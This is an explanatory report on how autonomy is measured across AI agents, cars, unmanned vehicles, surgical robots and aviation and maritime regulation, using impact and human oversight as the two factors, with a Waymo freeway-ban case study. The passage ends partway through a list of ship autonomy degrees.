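# Measuring the autonomy of AI systems by impact and human oversight

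## What does a measure of autonomy measure?

The autonomy of an AI system is the degree to which it decides and acts without human involvement once deployed. Engineers have graded machines on this property since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). The practice later spread to cars, surgical robots and aircraft. Companies and researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools that act on their surroundings, such as a web browser or a payment system.

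The scales differ in the number and names of their levels, but *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found the same two factors in regulators' definitions, industry standards and early schemes for AI. Impact is what the system's actions could do in the environment it reaches, and oversight is what people can do to direct, watch or stop it. Only oversight seems to relate to autonomy in the everyday sense, and people disagree about whether the score should include impact at all.

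Autonomy can also mean self-determination, as it does for people, but Cihon and colleagues use *decision autonomy*, a system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly ask how far developers designed an agent to operate without its user, but that user may be another AI system. Suppose one agent orders payments from another and approves each payment before it is made. For Feng and colleagues, the paying agent has little autonomy because its user approves every payment, but the pair has decision autonomy because no person oversees it.

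On either definition, autonomy is a property of a deployment rather than a model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, point to the harness, the software that turns a language model's output into actions and can hold an action back until somebody approves it. For example, users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, must approve every action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval, and the same model then acts without waiting for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as emerging from the model's behaviour, the way the user supervises it and the product's design together.

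### Autonomy, capability and risk

Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone lets it do so unaided. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that does well on benchmarks but has little autonomy because it must consult its user before each action. They also describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which has a great deal of autonomy because it runs in the background all day, doing sums without supervision.

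An employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval first, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil, and they rate every agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what it may do. One of their systems helps engineers who have to get through about 20,000 free-text field reports a year. It can write and run database queries, read engineering drawings and calculate equipment sizes, and Zheng and colleagues judge it technically fit to carry out whole tasks under supervision. The company nevertheless limits it to giving advice, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, a correct reading often depends on an engineer's tacit knowledge, and a crew that has installed wrongly sized equipment down a well cannot undo the mistake. At least the last of these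 reasons does not depend on how good the model is.

Zheng and colleagues do let capability set a ceiling on permission. Their weakest class, tools that return a result when called, may act only when a person invokes them. That looks too strict for simple machines. A thermostat would presumably fall into this class, and it runs for years without anyone invoking it, quite safely, because there is so little it can do. (The paper also concedes that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tight scope, which fits the thermostat better than the ceiling does.)

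Measurement practice has blurred the distinction further. Lassiter and Bent (2026) conclude from their survey of the field in *Defining AI Agents* that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. For instance, Cihon and colleagues' list of autonomy scales includes one from the research organisation METR, which grades AI systems by how long their tasks would take a human. This scale is useful, but as Anthropic points out, METR's tests run in an idealised setting with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. The results therefore describe what a model could do if left alone, and whether people do leave it alone has to be established separately for each deployment.

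Risk is different again. Lassiter and Bent report a formula for agents, which they take from work by Rabanser and colleagues:

$$\text{risk} = p \times s$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent breaks one of its limits during a task, and $s$ is the expected severity when it does, with 0.25 for a low-severity breach, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent that breaks its limits in 10 tasks out of 100, always at low severity, has a risk of 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. An agent that does so in only 4 tasks out of 100, but always at high severity, has a higher risk of 0.04 × 1 = 0.04. The formula has no term for human involvement, but people still affect the result. An approver who catches bad actions lowers $p$, and someone who can reverse them in time lowers $s$.

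Anthropic's data show that autonomy and risk can differ widely in practice. Its researchers had a Claude model rate 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10, and then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Automated checks on the health of a computer system averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records for a user averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These are a model's judgements, with no fixed criteria for each number, and Anthropic treats them as more meaningful for comparison than in absolute terms. The example relies only on comparison, since the health checks were rated higher than the record retrieval for autonomy and lower for risk.

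Autonomy still matters to risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graduated access to advanced AI, starts from the point that two equally capable systems can pose very different risks depending on how independently they act. It argues that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction. For example, an unsupervised system can keep repeating a mistake for hours that a supervisor would have caught the first time.

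### Impact, oversight and fallback

A company might use an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each bill and pays it unaided if it is for 5,000 euros or less. For larger bills, it asks a person. It logs its actions and can recall a payment for a short time after sending it.

Impact means the possible consequences of a system's actions, given the environment it can reach. The environment is the physical or digital surroundings in which the system operates, including any limits people have placed on its access. Impact depends on both the actions and the environment, so an agent that can run any code it writes is a modest danger on an isolated machine but a serious one on a computer full of company data with an open internet connection. The invoice agent's most important action is paying, and the damage it can do depends on how much money it can access. The 5,000-euro limit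 applies to each payment, but the description gives no limit on the total, so the agent could pay three bills of 4,900 euros, or 14,700 euros in all, without anyone's approval.

Oversight covers the ways people direct, approve, watch or stop what a system does. Specialists say a person is *in* the loop if each action needs their approval, *on* the loop if they can veto an action, and *off* the loop if they only learn of it afterwards. Oversight also depends on observability, which is how well a person can see what the system is doing, for example through displays or logs. The invoice agent's logs provide some oversight, but how much depends on whether anybody reads them in time to recall a payment.

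The 5,000-euro limit counts toward both impact and oversight, because it restricts what the agent can do alone and determines when a person steps in. If the company raised it to 50,000 euros, the agent's impact would increase and its oversight would decrease, so the two parts of a score are less independent than they look in separate columns.

Fallback is what happens, and who takes over, when a system fails or meets a situation it cannot handle. Cihon and colleagues, whose taxonomy scores agents on impact and oversight, list fallback under oversight but do not score it. It belongs there when a person takes over, but fits less well when the system recovers on its own, since a system that needs no human help is, if anything, more autonomous. When the invoice agent recalls a duplicate payment, for example, the recall involves human oversight if a clerk spotted the duplicate and ordered the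 recall. If the agent spotted the duplicate and recalled the money on its own, the company may be safer, but no person oversaw the recall.

On a plain reading of the definition, impact should not count towards autonomy. The usual defence of including it is the example of a washing machine. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) remark in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* that a washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle, yet people do not think of it as highly autonomous. Their framework, developed by a group under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore considers the complexity of a machine's mission and environment as well as its independence from humans. One could reply that the washing machine scores low simply because it decides almost nothing, but how much there is to decide depends on the task and the surroundings, which is roughly what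 the extra measures were meant to capture.

The argument against including impact in an autonomy score is that it can lead to double counting. *MAIAM* grades the consequences of failure in a given domain on a separate axis from autonomy. Multiplying that grade by an autonomy score that already included impact would count the same danger twice. Huang and colleagues seem to have recognized this problem. Their group first called its central concept "levels of autonomy", then renamed it "contextual autonomous capability" and kept the old term for independence from humans alone. A score built from impact and oversight is probably closer to a measure of unsupervised consequences than of independence, though unsupervised consequences may well be more useful to know about.

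### Why anyone measures it

Cihon and colleagues give three reasons for measuring autonomy: to judge risk, to choose controls and to settle who answers for harm. *MAIAM* uses autonomy to judge risk. A system at either of its two highest autonomy levels moves towards a higher risk tier, even if its capabilities alone would have left it in the tier below. For controls, the *ARC* framework links higher autonomy to more rigorous governance, and Cihon and colleagues say a measurement could inform choices about escalation paths, trials in restricted environments and gradual roll-outs.

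Liability is the hardest of the three. Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that responsibility is hard to allocate under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, when an agent causes harm in a way that its user did not fully choose and its developer did not specifically foresee. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Soder, Smakman and colleagues for the think tank interface, proposes tying liability to the level of autonomy. It borrows the idea from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once the vehicle is autonomous enough. For AI agents, the brief would leave liability largely with the user at the two lowest of five levels and shift it towards developers as the user's control shrinks.

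These uses call for different information. A court would want to know who could have prevented the harm. An insurer would care more about how large the harm could be. To make the invoice agent safer, the company using it would need to know which part of the arrangement was weak, because lowering the payment limit and having someone read the logs address different weaknesses.

### What a level is

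Most schemes report autonomy as a level on an ordered scale. Huang and colleagues describe levels as progressive indices, given as numbers or names, and say the steps between levels may be unequal and somewhat subjective.

That caveat concerns the type of scale. A nominal scale only sorts things into kinds. For example, a company might code German suppliers as 1 and French suppliers as 2 without ranking either above the other. An ordinal scale ranks things but doesn't fix the distances between them. An interval scale also makes those distances equal, so going from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius is the same change as going from 20 to 25.

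Autonomy levels are nearly always ordinal. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a four-step example from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). At step 1 the system only makes recommendations. At step 2 it proposes an action and proceeds if a person approves, at step 3 it acts unless a person stops it, and at step 4 it acts with no human involvement. The order is hard to dispute, but nothing establishes whether the move from 2 to 3, where the system no longer needs approval, is larger or smaller than the move from 3 to 4. Sums and averages of these numbers therefore have no fixed meaning.

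Even the order of the levels is sometimes unreliable. On *MAIAM*'s scale, which runs from 0 to 4, a level 1 system uses tools under human confirmation, a level 2 system carries out plans with human checkpoints, and a level 3 system works for long periods with delegated authority. The levels up to 3 mostly track how seldom a person steps in, but level 4 depends on whether the system can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. An agent that can start other agents but needs a person's approval each time would fit level 4 by its abilities and level 1 or 2 by its supervision.

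A single level also has to describe a system whose behaviour varies from moment to moment. Huang and colleagues distinguish the level people assign to a system overall from its level at a given instant, and leave open how the two are related. The invoice agent, for example, sends a bill for 5,000 euros straight to payment but holds one for 5,001 euros for a person.

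## How do scales for cars, robots and unmanned vehicles set their levels?

The ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 grade only how a person and a computer divide a decision between them. At level 1 the person does everything until handing the job to the computer to carry out. The computer works out the options at level 2, suggests one at level 3, and at level 4 selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it tells the person in time for them to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told. At level 7 the computer always reports, at level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 it decides whether to report. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

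The invoice agent would be at level 5 for bills above 5,000 euros, because a person approves each one. For smaller bills it would be at level 8 if a clerk has to open the log to learn of a payment. Raising the approval limit to 50,000 euros would put more bills under level 8, but the levels themselves would stay the same because the scale does not measure how much money is at stake. Later scales for vehicles kept the division of work between person and machine and added the surroundings in which the machine operates.

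### Five questions about a car

Carmakers and regulators describe driving systems with the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, first issued the standard in 2014. It largely adopted levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before and added one at the top. The 2021 edition, written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is still current. A successor has been in preparation since August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

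The levels concern what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task, which is operating a vehicle in traffic from moment to moment. The task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what happens there and planning manoeuvres. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel, even when software makes them. For instance, a robotaxi company's computer may choose which customer a car collects next, but that choice does not affect the car's level.

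A manufacturer can place a driving feature by working through five questions in order:

1. Does the system steer or control the speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If it does only one, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also watch the road and respond fully to objects and events? If not, it is at Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever the situation demands one? If not, it is at Level 3.
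5. Does it work only within a limited operational design domain, meaning the conditions, such as road types, speeds or weather, for which the manufacturer designed it? If so, it is at Level 4, and otherwise at Level 5.

The word "sustained" in the first question excludes systems that act only for a moment, so a car whose only automation is automatic emergency braking is at Level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also at Level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, is at Level 1. A feature that also keeps the car in its lane is at Level 2, but the driver still has to watch the road and correct the system's mistakes.

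SAE International assigns levels to features, and a car operates at the level of whichever feature is engaged. One car might offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a highway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. This avoids having to give a single level to a system whose behaviour varies. On the same principle, the invoice agent would have one level for small payments and another for large ones.

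### Who performs the fallback

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 has needed the most explaining. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between them among the main changes in the current edition, along with new terms for remote support. At both levels the system does all the driving and monitoring of the road, but the levels differ in what happens when the system can't continue.

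A Level 3 system that fails, or is about to leave its operational design domain, issues a request to intervene. It keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready to take over. This person, the "fallback-ready user", does not have to supervise the system but must be receptive to its alerts. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which people can do without listening out for one. The user must also notice failures that they can feel, such as a burst tyre, even if no alert comes. (How reliably real drivers manage any of this is a separate matter, since the level describes only what the manufacturer expects of them.)

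A Level 4 system must be able to deal with the problem alone by bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. In one of the standard's examples, a car in a city centre develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, parks at the side of the road and calls for help. Anyone inside is a passenger and may be asleep.

The distinction between Levels 3 and 4 depends on whether a feature is guaranteed to manage without a person, not on how often it does. Suppose a traffic-jam feature can pull onto the hard shoulder by itself whenever the shoulder is clear, which is 95 times out of 100. It is still at Level 3, because it relies on a person in the other 5 cases. SAE International rejects the description "partial Level 4" for such a feature. It also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5, a rule that marketing labels like "Level 2+" break.

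Level 3 and Level 4 can be hard to tell apart from outside the car because a vehicle at either level may stop in its lane. With a Level 3 feature, this may happen as a last resort if the user ignores a request to intervene. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as fallback. A Level 4 system may stop in its lane as a planned response, which SAE does count as fallback to a minimal risk condition.

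A car's level also depends on the role of remote staff. A car with nobody in it can still be at Level 3 if a remote person has to take over driving when the system fails. If the remote person only gives information or advice and the system keeps driving, the car remains at Level 4. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

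The definition sets no limit on how often a Level 4 car may ask for such help, which is a serious gap for measuring decision autonomy. A fleet whose cars consult a control room every ten minutes and one whose cars do so once a month could both be at Level 4, although people take part in far more of the first fleet's decisions.

Level 4 also can limit a person's ability to stop the system. Features at Levels 1 to 3 disengage immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5 the system may delay, for example until it has steered the car out of a tightly packed high-speed convoy that no human could safely drive in. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 removes the person's duty to act as the fallback and also weakens their power to take back control. These changes need not go together, because a manufacturer could build a car that handles every fallback itself and still gives up control immediately.

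### Where the car can drive

Levels 4 and 5 divide the work in the same way and differ only in the environments where the system can drive. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere in its region of the world where a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car. It may still pull over for a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road, since a person would have to do the same.

Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, because they need no driver and the track prevents nearly all unexpected events. As SAE International points out, a Level 3 car that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is a much greater technical achievement. The standard treats the division of roles and the driving conditions as independent dimensions in principle, but combines them in one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1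 to 4 therefore has to state the operational design domain as well as the level. "Level 4" alone could describe a vehicle that drives itself only in daylight, on one military base, at up to 25 miles per hour, or a car that drives itself along a motorway.

Some limits on a car's environment do not lower its level. SAE International would still allow a car to be called Level 5 if it could drive on any road in the United States but its maker kept it out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons. However, SAE accepts elsewhere in its standard that an operational design domain may reflect business considerations such as revenue and risk management. It is not obvious which rule would apply if a car could drive anywhere but a cautious company confined it to one city.

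The operational design domain describes how varied a vehicle's surroundings may be, not how much damage the vehicle could do in them. A campus shuttle moving at walking pace and a loaded lorry on a motorway can both be at Level 4, because weight does not affect the level and speed matters only as a condition of use. J3016 therefore covers human involvement and part of the environment, but not the consequences of an error.

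### Levels that nobody measures

SAE International says that manufacturers assign levels rather than measure them. No practical set of tests could prove that a feature belongs at a given level, because the level expresses what the designers intended. A user who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still counts as the fallback-ready user. A Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 because it cannot handle one particular road. A Level 4 prototype remains at Level 4 during road tests, even if a test driver supervises it throughout and intervenes when necessary.

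The last of these rules parts company with the idea that autonomy belongs to a deployment. Under a test driver's constant supervision, the prototype acts with little decision autonomy, yet it has the same level as a finished robotaxi with empty seats. J3016 grades the design. (SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous" altogether, partly because driving systems follow algorithms and obey users' commands, and so do not govern themselves.)

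The standard's levels look ordinal as a ranking of how much of the driving the machine does, because from Level 0 to Level 4 the system takes over more of the work at each step and keeps the work it already had. The standard nevertheless describes them as "nominal, rather than ordinal", which would make Level 4 different in kind from Level 3 but no higher. Its reason is that the numbers imply nothing about merit, technical sophistication or the order in which companies should introduce features. This narrower point is fair, and the airport shuttle illustrates it.

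### Waymo and the construction zones

Events in California in November 2026 are a good test of what these rules capture. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas and used freeways in some of them. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to the company's permit. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow the vehicles behind them. The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Safety problems had already led it to halt freeway rides in California once that year.

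Before the order, Waymo's service matched SAE International's description of Level 4. The system steered, braked, watched the road and was responsible for the fallback, all within a limited domain. After the order, the answers to all five questions are the same. The domain is smaller, because the cars may still use surface streets but not freeways, but the level is still 4. Neither the incidents nor the regulator's finding could have changed it, because under J3016 a performance deficiency does not automatically alter a level.

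The failure could have happened in two ways. Active roadworks may have been outside the cars' operational design domain, as they are in one of the standard's examples, a feature for freeways in good repair and "not under construction". If so, the cars should have detected that they were about to leave their domain and performed the fallback, since SAE International expects every feature at Levels 3 and 4 to enforce its own limits. Or roadworks may have been inside the domain, and the cars failed at the ordinary driving task of recognising a closure and responding to it.

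On either account, the fallback could help only if the system recognised that something was wrong. The standard gives an example close to this case, in which a Level 4 car meets an unannounced construction zone, signals to a remote assistant that it cannot proceed, and receives a new path around the works. The car gets help only because it detects that it cannot proceed. If it mistook a closed lane for an open one, it would not stop or signal to the assistant.

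At Level 2 a driver is watching the road and might well have noticed the cones. Level 3 removes that independent check, and Level 4 also removes the person's duty to take over. Both levels rely heavily on the system to notice its own mistakes, which seems to me a weakness in the usual emphasis on fallback.

The DMV's order is also more specific than a level could be. According to a DMV spokesperson quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), it prohibits Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways". As worded there, the order depends on the type of road and on whether the car has a driver. J3016 records the type of road in the operational design domain, separately from the level, and doesn't record whether a test car has a driver.

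The safety of a fallback also depends on the road. A car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane or by making a longer manoeuvre out of traffic, and SAE International expects the choice to reflect the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. Stopping in lane is more dangerous on a freeway than on a quiet street, so a car's fallback may be adequate in one part of its domain and poor in another, even though a single level covers both.

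### Three axes for unmanned vehicles

In 2007, a working group under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published ALFUS, a framework that separates the factors J3016 combines into one level. Huang and colleagues describe an unmanned system on three axes, and their draft reference table grades each axis from 0 to 10.

| Axis | What the metrics cover | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
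| Mission complexity | Breakdown of tasks, collaboration, planning, awareness of the situation | Simple either-or tasks | Missions for teams of teams, with all planning in real time |
| Environmental complexity | Share of choices that work, rate of change, how well the system can make out its surroundings | Static and simple | Few workable choices, rapid change, high uncertainty |
| Human independence | People's share of the mission time and planning, the kind of orders they give, their workload | Remote control | Almost no human interaction |

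Some of the metrics for human independence are simple to compute. One is the time people spend intervening divided by the length of the mission. If an operator steers a robot for 12 minutes of a 60-minute search, the ratio is 0.2. Another is the kind of instruction a person gives, from controlling individual motors at the lowest level, through setting a route, to assigning a whole mission at the highest. The group considered adding Sheridan's 1978 scale to the human independence axis as another metric, "robotic independence", but left that for later work.

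For the environment, Huang and colleagues propose a ratio:

$$\text{environmental complexity} = \frac{\text{choices open to the robot}}{\text{choices that meet its objective}}$$

In the middle of a large flat field, a robot can move in any direction, so the ratio of available directions to workable ones is 1. If it can move in eight directions but only two lead onward, the ratio is 8/2 = 4. If no direction works, the complexity is infinite. Huang and colleagues noticed that this ratio ignores how hard it is to carry out a correct choice. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble both score 1 because each offers only one way to go, and it is correct. The group therefore adds a difficulty rating, under which a bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle counts as highly restrictive.

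To score a mission, an evaluator breaks it down into smaller tasks, scores the lowest-level tasks on each metric and combines the results upwards. The score on an axis is a weighted average:

$$\text{axis score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the score on metric $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight the evaluator gives it. The framework's worked example departs from this formula. In it, a task called "move to standoff position" scores 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2. Huang and colleagues divide by the number of metrics, which gives (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 2.2, gives about 7.1.

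The difference can push a score off the scale. With the same weights, a task that scored 10 on both metrics would get (10 + 12) / 2 = 11 on a ten-point scale. The group had not decided whether weights should add up to a fixed number, and for the time being it recommended only weights of 0 for irrelevant metrics and 1 for relevant ones. This avoids the problem as long as the evaluator leaves the irrelevant metrics out of the count.

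Averaging scores can be misleading. Huang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle with poor perception and sophisticated tactical behaviour. If it scored 2 for perception and 8 for tactics, the average would be 5, but good tactics are of little use if the vehicle can't perceive its surroundings. They suggest using the lower score in such cases.

### Why the group gave up "levels of autonomy"

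At the group's first workshop, in 2003, participants defined the level of autonomy by all three axes together, although the term conventionally refers only to independence from humans. The group later called this combined measure "contextual autonomous capability", where the context is the mission and the environment. It also renamed the human axis, originally "human-robot interaction", so that a higher score would mean more independence and all three axes would run in the same direction.

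The discussions raised the question of whether an ant and an unmanned vehicle have the same level of autonomy if both act entirely on their own. Huang and colleagues answer that the two might well have the same number for human independence, but in totally different contexts, which is why the name needed to include context. They were unsure whether scores from different programmes could be compared. Even the complexity of an environment depends partly on the machine, since a large ground vehicle can cross a wide ditch that stops a small one, while the small one can cross a narrow bridge that stops the large one.

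An evaluator could also average the three axis scores into a single index. The group thought this was possible but would probably over-simplify, and it greyed out the index in a diagram of the framework. In the group's own examples, a system with scores of 5 for mission, 5 for environment and 5 for human independence has the same total, 15, as one with scores of 2, 5 and 8. In the draft reference table, a human independence score of 5 means that people interact with the system 36% to 65% of the time, and a score of 8 means 6% to 35%. An organisation buying one of these systems could not tell from the total how many operators to hire.

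The axes also overlap. Walls and trees are part of the environment, but getting past them is part of a navigation mission. The group considered merging the environment and mission axes but kept both. It could not agree on whether a mission becomes less complex when a person helps with it.

In ALFUS, unlike in recent schemes for AI, a higher score implies less risk for a fixed mission. Huang and colleagues propose that risk grows with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the capability the system has, so a more capable machine is less likely to fail. *MAIAM*, by contrast, moves more autonomous systems towards higher risk tiers. Both can be right, since ALFUS concerns a machine failing at an assigned job and *MAIAM* concerns what an unsupervised system might do. The complexity axes of ALFUS are therefore a poor substitute for a measure of impact. A rescue robot crawling through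 rubble faces a very complex environment but can do little harm there. ALFUS covers potential harm only in places, such as the safety and risk levels among its metrics for mission complexity.

The framework was also unfinished when it was published. The scales for several metrics were still "to be defined", and the group had not decided what would count as a low, medium or high workload for an operator. The framework is more useful as a list of things to measure than as an instrument that would give two evaluators the same result.

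### Medical robots

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed levels of autonomy for medical robots in *Science Robotics* in 2017. Their scale runs from 0 to 5, like the one for cars, and its top three levels have nearly the same names (conditional, high and full autonomy), but the person's role is quite different.

| Level | Person's part in a car (SAE International) | Person's part with a medical robot (Yang and colleagues) |
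|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does all the driving | Commands the robot's movements |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed, and watches the road | Keeps continuous control while the robot guides or assists |
| 2 | Watches the road and supervises | Starts a task and monitors the robot as it performs it |
| 3 | Takes over on request | Selects or approves a strategy that the robot has generated |
| 4 | None, within the operational design domain | Supervises, as a qualified doctor, while the robot makes medical decisions |
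| 5 | None | None |

At Level 2, for example, a surgeon might indicate where a row of stitches should go and let the robot sew it. At Level 4, the robot operates like a trainee surgeon supervised by a senior colleague. Level 4 cars need no supervision, so someone who applied the car scale to surgery would wrongly expect a Level 4 robot to operate without a surgeon present.

The medical scale is based mostly on decision-making, and in that respect it is closer to Sheridan and Verplank's scale than to J3016. It has no equivalent of J3016's operational design domain, so a robot that performs one narrow procedure can share a level with one that performs many. The level also does not depend on what the robot is operating on, although a slip near the spinal cord is far more serious than one during a hair transplant.

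Lee, Baker and colleagues applied a version of these levels to real products in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024). They screened 37,981 records from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases and identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86% (42 robots) were at Level 1 and 6% (3 robots) were at Level 3, which leaves 4 at Level 2. None was at Level 4 or 5.

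Yang and colleagues put robots that only follow the surgeon's hands at Level 0. The review's scale started at Level 1 and had no separate level for them, so some of the 42 robots may belong a step lower on Yang and colleagues' scale. A hospital choosing among surgical robots would learn little from a scale that puts six out of every seven at the same level.

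## What do laws and regulators ask about autonomy?

Five recent regimes for autonomous systems handle autonomy differently. Europe's aviation regulator sorts AI systems into numbered levels, while British law only distinguishes self-driving cars from other cars. The International Maritime Organization once distinguished four degrees of ship autonomy, but its new code describes each function of a ship separately. The European Union's AI law mentions levels of autonomy without defining them. Singapore's guidance on AI agents treats autonomy as one of several risk factors.

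### One line for self-driving cars

A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" in Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to step in immediately.

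The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass it on motorways and fail it on city streets. Ministers must also publish safety principles. These must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* by the law firm SHMA.

The first part of the test resembles SAE International's J3016 because it concerns what the designers intended, and its monitoring condition falls roughly between Levels 2 and 3. The second part, which requires safe and legal travel, has no counterpart in J3016. Waymo's cars stayed at Level 4 after driving into construction zones, but a car that kept driving into them in Britain could fail this part of the test.

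An authorised feature has one of two modes. A "user-in-charge" feature drives for only part of a journey and needs somebody in the car who can drive the rest. A "no-user-in-charge" feature needs no such person, and a licensed operator oversees the journey instead. These modes don't match Levels 3 and 4. Suppose a car handles everything on the motorway, including a safe stop if something fails, but needs a human driver after the exit. The feature would be Level 4 under J3016, but British law would still require a user-in-charge. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature that passed the test would need one too.

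When a user-in-charge feature can't continue, the car issues a "transition demand" for the person to take control within a set period. The period must be long enough for them to get ready, and the car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. It must also be able to cope safely if the person never responds. J3016 allows a Level 3 feature to have this ability but does not require it.

The transition demand also determines who is liable. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge is a person who is in the car and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it while the feature is engaged. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives, but this protection ends when the transition period does. If the period lasts ten seconds, the person commits no offence when the car breaks the speed limit five seconds after the demand, but may commit one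 if it does so after fifteen seconds and they have not taken over. A single level for the feature could not determine who is liable, because liability can change during one drive.

British officials had doubts about the SAE levels well before this law. *INSYTE*, by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, quotes a government minister who told Parliament, during debates on an earlier automated vehicle law, that the levels "lack the precision needed for technical standards". SAE International has since clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4, so the complaint may matter less now. But regulators would still have a larger problem even with clearer definitions, because manufacturers assign the levels themselves and no test can confirm them.

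The scheme is not yet in full operation. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until their safety principles take effect. Carrilho reported on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that the government aims to implement the scheme fully in 2027.

### Levels of authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI systems by how they share authority with people. A Level 1 system assists a person, for example by analysing information or suggesting a decision. A Level 2 system takes decisions automatically under human oversight. EASA has published guidance for these two levels. Level 3 covers "advanced automation", where the person may supervise from a distance or be absent.

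Each level has two parts. At Level 1A the system helps a person perceive and understand a situation, and at Level 1B it helps them choose what to do. Level 2A is cooperation, in which the person and the system follow a fixed division of tasks and the system serves the person's goal. Level 2B is collaboration, in which they share a goal and can redistribute tasks as they go. At Level 3A a person steps in only when the system alerts them, and at Level 3B no one steps in.

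mefby's independent guide, *EASA AI Concept Paper*, describes the step from Level 2 to Level 3 as the most important, because the person is still mainly responsible at Level 2B. That seems right, and the step resembles the point in J3016 where the driver may stop watching the road. The step from 2A to 2B is less clearly an increase in autonomy, because a fixed division of tasks could give the machine almost every decision and a flexible one could leave most of them with the pilot.

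EASA considers impact separately from a system's level. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposed rules, the agency describes safety impact as "an additional criterion" for deciding how much assurance a system needs. Suppose one program suggests wording for a maintenance log and another suggests where a pilot should land after an engine failure. Both would be at Level 1 because they leave the decision to a person. But bad advice from the second could kill everyone on board, so its maker would have to supply much stronger evidence that it works. Since danger does not raise the level, EASA avoids counting impact twice.

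Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA's first formal proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, and that the agency planned a second for 2026 to write the framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. For Level 3, EASA has so far released a draft of its concept paper for comment.

### Ships: from four degrees to separate functions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began reviewing its rules for autonomous ships in 2018. For that review, it distinguished four degrees of autonomy, which the shipping news site gCaptain still uses to explain the subject:

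1. The crew is on board and in control, with some automated processes and decision support.
2. People control the ship remotely, with a crew on board.
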